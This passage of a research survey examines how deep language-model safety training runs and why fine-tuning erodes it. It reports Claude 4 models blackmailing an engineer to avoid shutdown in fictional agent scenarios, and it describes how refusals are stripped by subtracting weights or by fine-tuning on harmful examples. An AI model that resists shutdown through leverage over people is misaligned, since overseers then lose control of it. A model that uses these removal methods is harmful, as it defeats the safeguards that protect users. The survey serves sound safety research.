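This experiment also shows that separability has little to do with how far into a response the safety training reaches. The deeper model is Meta's chat model plus an update, which Qi and colleagues could subtract exactly because they had both models' weights.

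### Deeper responses and internal signals

Later training methods produce changes that extend further into the answer or occur elsewhere in it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely an aligned model is than an unaligned one to produce each token of an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, the average difference in log probability was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with staged training. If these are natural logarithms, the typical token became about 27 times less likely with the baseline and about 8,100 times less likely with staged training. Even the baseline therefore affected tokens beyond the opening.

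*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that first assesses the request in writing and then decides whether to help. Its behavior differs from the unaligned model's throughout the assessment, differs most near the decision, and becomes almost identical again afterwards. A few positions still control the outcome, but the model has to reason before it reaches them, so the outcome does not depend on a fixed opening phrase.

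Output probabilities can also understate what a model represents internally. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's reply into the middle of an answer and examined the model's internal activity at that point. A simple linear classifier could use this activity to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and it did so more easily the further the answer had progressed. The activity at ordinary answer tokens gave a much weaker signal. A model can thus continue a harmful answer even when its internal activity clearly marks the answer as harmful. Safety training may still be present at later positions in an answer, even if it has little effect on what the model says there.

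### What later training undoes

Shallow responses and poor persistence are connected. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. They designed a loss that penalises changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones. After a full run, the harmful rate was 4.6% with this loss and 88.9% with the ordinary one. Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised the rate to 3.2% with the new loss and 23.4% with the ordinary one. The new loss protects a company's fine-tuning service, where the company chooses the loss, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use any loss they like.

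The more general question is why harmless training should weaken refusals at all. One family of answers says that pretraining pulls the model back.

**Elasticity.** Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a language model as a program for compressing text. Let $D_1$ be a large pretraining dataset, $D_2$ a small alignment dataset and $D_3$ an even smaller set of new data. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two, then as the new data grows,

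$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\quad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional, up to constant factors". If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the softer one gives way more. In their experiments, fine-tuned models lost aligned behaviour quickly at first and more slowly as they approached their pretraining behaviour, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

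The theorem assumes the model has been fitted to all three datasets as one mixture, in which order doesn't matter. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and can outweigh far larger amounts of earlier text. The theorem also applies to small datasets in general, so a small dataset of poetry or tax law would be just as elastic as one of safety examples.

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) claims more specifically that early training phases leave behind a direction along which later fine-tuning drifts back. This direction is in the model's internal activity, not its weights. The cosine between the drift and this direction was 0.43 after the first step of harmless fine-tuning and 0.65 by step 20, when about 42% of the drift's squared length lay along it. Blocking movement in this direction reduced the rate of harmful answers at the end of fine-tuning from 19.0% to 8.5%,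 with little loss on the new task.

The blocking experiment is the better evidence because it shows that the direction affects behaviour. The cosines exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions, but internal activity normally varies much more in some directions than in others, so many meaningful directions might pass that test. Blocking the direction still left more than 40% of the harmful answers, and according to the paper, there may be other safety directions.

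A drift like this can happen without the weights returning to their old values. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* found that old behaviour returned after fine-tuning had reversed only a tiny fraction of a weight edit.

### Explanations without a pull from pretraining

**Curvature.** Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from a puzzle. If safety is sensitive to only a few directions in weight space, an unrelated update should almost always miss them. They cite work in which removing 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, whereas removing a similar share elsewhere left its abilities intact. Their answer is that training can start out perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then curve into them. They prove this under three conditions:

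- Safety is sharply sensitive to a small set of directions.
- The first steps of fine-tuning have almost no component in those directions.
- The curvature of the new task's loss bends later steps towards them.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let safety depend on $b$ alone, and let the new task have the loss

$$L(a,b)=-a-c\,ab$$

Training starts at $a=b=0$, where the slope in the direction of $b$ is zero, so the first step changes only $a$. As $a$ grows, the slope for $b$ becomes $-ca$ and $b$ starts to move. After a short training time $t$, $a\approx t$ and $b\approx ct^2/2$. If the damage to safety is $\tfrac12\lambda b^2$, it equals

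$$\tfrac18\,\lambda c^2t^4$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Safety can therefore look stable for a while and then fail quickly.

The degradation that Springer and colleagues call inevitable is inevitable only if the three conditions hold. With $c=0$, no degradation occurs. They also say that existing defences that keep updates out of safety-sensitive directions address only the start of training. This is true of a defence that checks only the first gradient, but a projection applied at every step would hold $b$ at zero throughout the example above. It would fail only if the sensitive directions changed during training or had been misidentified.

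**Rebound.** In Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, the tendency to revert depends on the model's present state. Let $\pi^{+}$ be the probability that the model ends up giving an aligned answer, and $\pi^{-}=1-\pi^{+}$. Let $\tilde\pi^{+}_i$ be the probability that the next token is $i$ when the answer turns out aligned, and $\tilde\pi^{-}_i$ the same for misaligned answers. In the simplest version of their theory, a step of supervised fine-tuning changes the chance of an aligned answer in proportion to

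$$\pi^{+}\pi^{-}\Big[\underbrace{-\pi^{+}\textstyle\sum_i(\tilde\pi^{+}_i)^2+\pi^{-}\sum_i(\tilde\pi^{-}_i)^2}_{\text{rebound}}+\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i(\tilde\pi^{+}_i-\tilde\pi^{-}_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving force}}\Big]$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the training data in which the next token is $i$. Text that resembles neither kind of answer has a driving force of about zero, which leaves only the rebound.

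The sums of squares measure how concentrated each kind of answer is on a few openings. Suppose 90% of a model's answers to harmful prompts are refusals and the rest are misaligned answers spread evenly over ten openings. If every refusal begins with the same token, the rebound is $-0.9\times1+0.1\times0.1=-0.89$. If refusals are also spread evenly over ten openings, it is $-0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.1=-0.08$, about one-eleventh as strong. According to Qi and colleagues, Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with either "I cannot" or "I apologize", so by this account its refusals should have been easy to undo.

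The rebound works in both directions, so a model that has become almost entirely misaligned should drift back towards aligned answers. Under elasticity, it should instead return to the pretraining distribution. The two predictions differ most for a model whose latest training made it more aligned or more misaligned than its base, because the rebound depends only on the model's current probabilities, while elasticity depends on the base.

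Huang and colleagues also predicted that a model that has lost its alignment would regain it faster than it first learned it, and they observed this for safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment. Later training can evidently stop a model from refusing while leaving much of safety training's effect in place.

A model can lose its refusals in two ways that look the same in a conversation. If the safety update is subtracted exactly, the model returns to its earlier weights and should need as much training to become safe as it did originally. Fine-tuning the refusals away leaves some of the update in place, so retraining should be quicker. The speed of retraining could therefore be used to measure how much of the safety update remains.

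### How far safety training carries

A behaviour can survive later training and still appear only in situations like those in the training data. For example, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios where an AI agent faced being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that this happened mainly because nearly all the safety training had used ordinary chats, so when the models acted as agents with tools, they fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how AIs in stories behave. They misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

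They tried several ways to close the gap and measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took a harmful action in three kinds of scenario.

| Further training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
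| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice dataset was the least like the test and by far the smallest, and it gave the best overall result in a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. The dataset's quality mattered a great deal, since the harmful rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values.

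These results are hard to reconcile with the argument from separability. Each row describes an update to the same starting weights, so Anthropic could subtract any of these updates exactly. Although they are equally separable, some changed behaviour far beyond the training examples, while others barely changed it in scenarios close to those examples.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's values and on stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also aimed at harmlessness, so it tested persistence much less severely than training on an unrelated task would have.

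Other results from researchers at Anthropic are mixed on how well safety training generalises. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training frequently fails to generalise, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow settings. These findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues selected methods by their scores on clearly defined failures. Lindsey also reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is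 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to judge from a model's text alone whether a value has carried over to a new situation.

How an update generalises can depend on the weights it is applied to. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing their intended values before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. Measuring only the fine-tuning update would therefore miss part of the explanation for a model's values, and subtracting it would leave the effect of the documents in place.

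### Building safety in before there is a base model

Every form of subtraction assumes that the earlier weights contain knowledge that the later model withholds. Filtering the pretraining data makes that assumption false for the filtered material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material on biological hazards, so the base model never learned it. Someone who recovered that base model perfectly would have a model that complies with requests about those hazards but lacks the filtered knowledge needed to answer them.

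Filtering provides depth in ability, and it also helps with persistence, because the filtered model was very hard to teach the missing material later. But filtering works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. No filter can remove the ability to write an insulting message without making the model worse at writing in general. Someone can also put the missing text in the prompt, and a model that reasons well may be able to use it. Filtering also removes the knowledge for legitimate users, including people who design vaccines.

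Gradient routing is meant to avoid this last cost. It is a way of training in which the developer controls which weights each piece of text can change. In a simple version, each weight matrix is a sum,

$$W=W_{\text{main}}+W_{\text{module}}$$

and when the training text concerns a dangerous subject, the program sets the gradient for $W_{\text{main}}$ to zero. Only the module learns from that text. Deleting the module afterwards should remove the knowledge and leave the other abilities in place. Anthropic describes research with the same aim, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), in which knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses sits in modules that someone can switch on or off.

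Here the developer builds the separation in from the start, so no theorem about rank or sparsity is needed. The module can have full rank and hold knowledge acquired throughout pretraining, so this is another case in which part of a model is perfectly separable without being shallow.

Subtracting a post-training update removes the safeguard, whereas subtracting a module removes the dangerous ability. If a developer releases a file with the module included but switched off, anyone with the file can switch it back on. The developer can avoid this by publishing only $W_{\text{main}}$, which contains no copy of the module, and giving the full model to vetted researchers.

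The weak point is labelling, because a chemistry paper that nobody marked as dangerous trains the main weights, and some of the knowledge can leak into them. A developer could check for leaks by deleting the module and measuring how much training the remaining model needs to regain the knowledge, compared with a model that never saw the text.
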